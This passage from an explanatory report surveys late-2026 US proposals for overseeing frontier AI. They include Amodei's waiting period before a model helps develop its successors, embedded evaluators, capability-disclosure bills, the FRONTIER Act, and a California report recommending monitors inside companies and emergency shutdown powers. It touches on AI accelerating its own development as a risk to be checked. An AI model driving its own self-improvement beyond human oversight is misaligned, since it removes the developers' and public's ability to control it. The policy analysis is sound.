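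Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors, and Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. The wait is meant to slow AI's acceleration of its own development. It could also give outside testers time to work before the company begins to depend on the model, which would ease the rush caused by release deadlines.

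Amodei's proposals had some support outside Anthropic. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, supported the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but argued that Anthropic should go much further and seek a pause. Mowshowitz strongly agreed that states should stay free to act and that companies should remain liable for harm. Terry's (2026) claim in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" is therefore too sweeping.

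### What else lawmakers are considering

In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the framework would let the federal government examine this work more closely. Companies do much of the work with unreleased models, so disclosure could reveal that a model has an unannounced skill at AI research, but it would reveal little about whether a model could help with a pathogen.

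The FRONTIER Act would require model cards, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November, Representative Lori Trahan, an original sponsor, outlined a revised version that lets states set stricter rules and adds AI self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks.

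| Proposal | Would it compel disclosure of a capability before release? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | To the Commerce Department, if an evaluator finds an imminent risk. Regular risk reports, part of the framework behind the draft, might tell the public |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, October 2026 | To the government, and mainly about the use of AI in developing models |
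| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | In effect to licensed testers and embedded evaluators. To the public if the capability causes a serious incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, revised in November | Possibly, through audits, incident reports and continuing assessments |

Two other bills deal with disclosure more directly. One, introduced in the House on June 25, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Its subject is closer than any other bill's to what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, though the public would see a report only if someone published it. The other is a transparency bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce its disclosure requirements, according to Gold's *Senators move to force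 AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

Congress has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees passed over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation. But the White House may be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

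California may act first. On November 18, it released a report commissioned by Newsom that recommends independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency powers to shut systems down. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January. A monitor could learn of a new capability long before release, but whether the public would hear about it depends on what the legislature lets the monitor publish.
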